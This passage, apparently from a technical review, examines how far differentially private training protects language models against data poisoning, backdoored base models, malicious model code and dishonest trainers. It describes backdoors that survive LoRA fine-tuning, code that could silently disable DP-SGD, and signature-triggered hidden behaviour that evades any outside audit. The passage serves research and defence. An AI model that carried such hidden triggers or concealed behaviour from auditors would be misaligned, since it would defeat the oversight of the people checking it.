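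That is a good result for privacy, but a poisoned model could pass the same test. A model with Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would write new gibberish after the trigger, without copying the poisoned documents. The test also samples only a million passages from a dataset of trillions of tokens, so it would be very unlikely to include any of the 250 poisoned documents. A direct test would plant the same documents in a private training run and an ordinary one, then compare how the two models respond to the trigger.

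The film-review experiment by Waheed and colleagues is the most direct fine-tuning test with a stated ε. Each sentence was one record, so no document was split across privacy units. DP-SGD at ε = 8 blocked the attack with 67 poisoned sentences but largely failed with 673. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 falls between these, in a range that Waheed and colleagues did not test. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Waheed and colleagues' model chose between two labels and didn't generate text.

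Waheed and colleagues suggest that 67 poisoned sentences act as outliers, which clipping and noise suppress, while 3,367 form a subpopulation whose gradients point the same way. If that is right, the number of examples at which private training stops working should depend on how easily a model learns the trigger as a pattern. A trigger that is harder to learn might need more than 673 sentences, and a better-designed attack might need fewer than 67. Results from one trigger word on one dataset can't show how much the number varies.

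Poison can also make a model leak other people's data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) planted examples that made language models memorise secrets the attacker had never seen. An attacker with access only to the training data could extract up to 86% of the secrets from ordinary language models. DP-SGD stopped the models from writing the secrets out, but the researchers report that they could still recover them by comparing the model's loss on different candidates.

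A valid differential privacy guarantee covers anything an attacker computes from the finished model, including its losses. This attack is therefore not a way around differential privacy, although Al Mamun and colleagues present it as one. Suppose the secret appears in one training sequence and is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers. At ε = 2, with negligible δ, no attack can pick the right number more than 0.74% of the time, whatever poison is in the data. The attack can reliably recover secrets only if the privacy budget is much looser than that, the secret is in several sequences, or there are few plausible candidates. The result is a reason not to rely on weak guarantees, or on tests that only check what a model writes.

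### A base model that someone has tampered with

Most developers who use DP-SGD on a language model start from a model that somebody else pretrained, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything already in that model, including backdoors. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) shows that a model fine-tuned with DP-SGD can still reveal who was in the pretraining data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

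Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a base model's backdoors in place. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in a language model's weights typically still succeed nearly 100% of the time after a developer fine-tunes the model with LoRA. On one film-review task, the fine-tuned model had 92% accuracy and a 99.7% attack success rate. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who publish a compromised model without knowing how others will use it. The backdoor stays dormant while each downstream user fine-tunes the model, so one tampered model can affect many products.

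No one seems to have published a test of whether these backdoors survive private fine-tuning, and the result is hard to predict. Clipping and noise limit what the model learns from clean examples, including anything that might have overwritten the backdoor, so a backdoor might survive private fine-tuning better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the noise also disturbs the weights that the backdoor depends on, and enough of it might break the link between the trigger and the behaviour. With LoRA, the noise affects only the small set of added parameters, so the weights that contain the backdoor do not change.

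A developer worried about the base model would do better to inspect it. Zhao and colleagues search for words that make the model's internal representations of different inputs unusually alike, then watch for those words while the model is in use and retrain it to ignore them. They report that, in tests on 15 models and nine tasks, this method found more than 98.3% of the backdoors and reduced attack success to the level seen in clean models. The triggers in these attacks were particular words, and the method might do worse against a trigger such as a writing style.

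A tampered base model can also make private fine-tuning less protective. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of pretrained models so that the fine-tuned model would store recoverable copies of individual training examples. They reconstructed dozens of examples from image and text models. When the victim used DP-SGD, the leakage nearly matched the maximum that the privacy proof allows. Some developers choose a loose privacy budget, such as ε above 9, because real leakage is usually far below this maximum. Feng and Tramèr conclude that developers can't count on this if they don't trust the base model.

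The guarantee still holds in these experiments, because DP-SGD's proof makes no assumption about the starting weights, but the extra protection beyond the guarantee disappears. This matters for poisoning because nearly all of private training's success against backdoors comes from that extra protection, and the experiments that show it started from untampered weights. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows a single example to multiply the probability of an outcome by almost 3,000. An attacker who supplied both the base model and a few fine-tuning examples might get much closer to that limit than an attacker who supplied only the examples. Feng and Tramèr showed this for leaked data but did not test planted behaviour.

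This kind of tampering is hard to notice from a model's performance. In another paper from the same year with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues altered a small language model so that an attacker could more easily tell which records a victim had used to fine-tune it. With 1% of unused records wrongly flagged, the attacker identified 87.4% of the used ones, compared with 4.9% when the base model was clean. The victim's fine-tuned model had the same loss on ordinary text in both cases. These victims didn't use private training.

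*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code that comes with a model and captures secrets from the fine-tuning data. Under ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the attack succeeded every time. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced its success to zero but also removed more than half of what the model gained from fine-tuning. However, the attacker's code runs inside the training process, so it could detect DP-SGD and switch it off without giving the owner any reason to suspect that the protection was missing.

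### A trainer who only claims to train privately

Many organisations use models that other companies trained, and they have to trust the trainer's claim that the training was private. Private training reduces accuracy and requires more computation, so a trainer has a motive to skip it or to use less noise than it advertises.

An audit of the finished model can expose a false privacy claim by finding more leakage than the stated ε allows, but a clean audit can't prove that a trainer who expects to be audited trained privately. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* for auditors who can only submit datasets to a training service and examine the models it returns. A dishonest service can train privately unless the data contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and ignore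 privacy altogether when it does. An auditor without the key has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature, so the service passes every test. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.

The same trick works on a finished model that users can only query. The service answers normally unless a query contains the signature, in which case it reveals the training data. In principle, the signature could trigger any other response the trainer chose, so a dishonest trainer can also plant behaviour that no outside test will find. Private training doesn't prevent this, because the behaviour doesn't come from the training data.

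In federated learning, the server may be the dishonest party. The server in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reconstructs information from participants' updates and uses it to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. Participants tried to prevent this by clipping their updates and adding noise before sending them. This defence clearly reduced the quality of the model's answers but did not stop the attack, even when combined with secure aggregation. The participants kept the noise low enough for training to converge, so the result is weak evidence about what stricter privacy would have done.

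A trainer could instead use cryptography to prove that it clipped the gradients and added the noise, without revealing the data or the model. Earlier proofs were slow because they had to check nearly all the computation in a training run. One took about 100 hours for a logistic regression model on MNIST. Bell and colleagues designed a private training method in which the verifier has to check only n gradients for a dataset of n examples, even if training used far more. A check of similar size to the earlier one took three hours on a laptop.

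Their method works only for convex problems, in which any solution that is best among its neighbours is also the best overall. These include logistic regression but not the training of neural networks. For a language model, a trainer would have to check the run step by step instead. For VaultGemma, that would mean verifying a gradient for each time a sequence appeared in a batch, about 52 billion in total, as well as the noise for a billion parameters in each of 100,000 steps.
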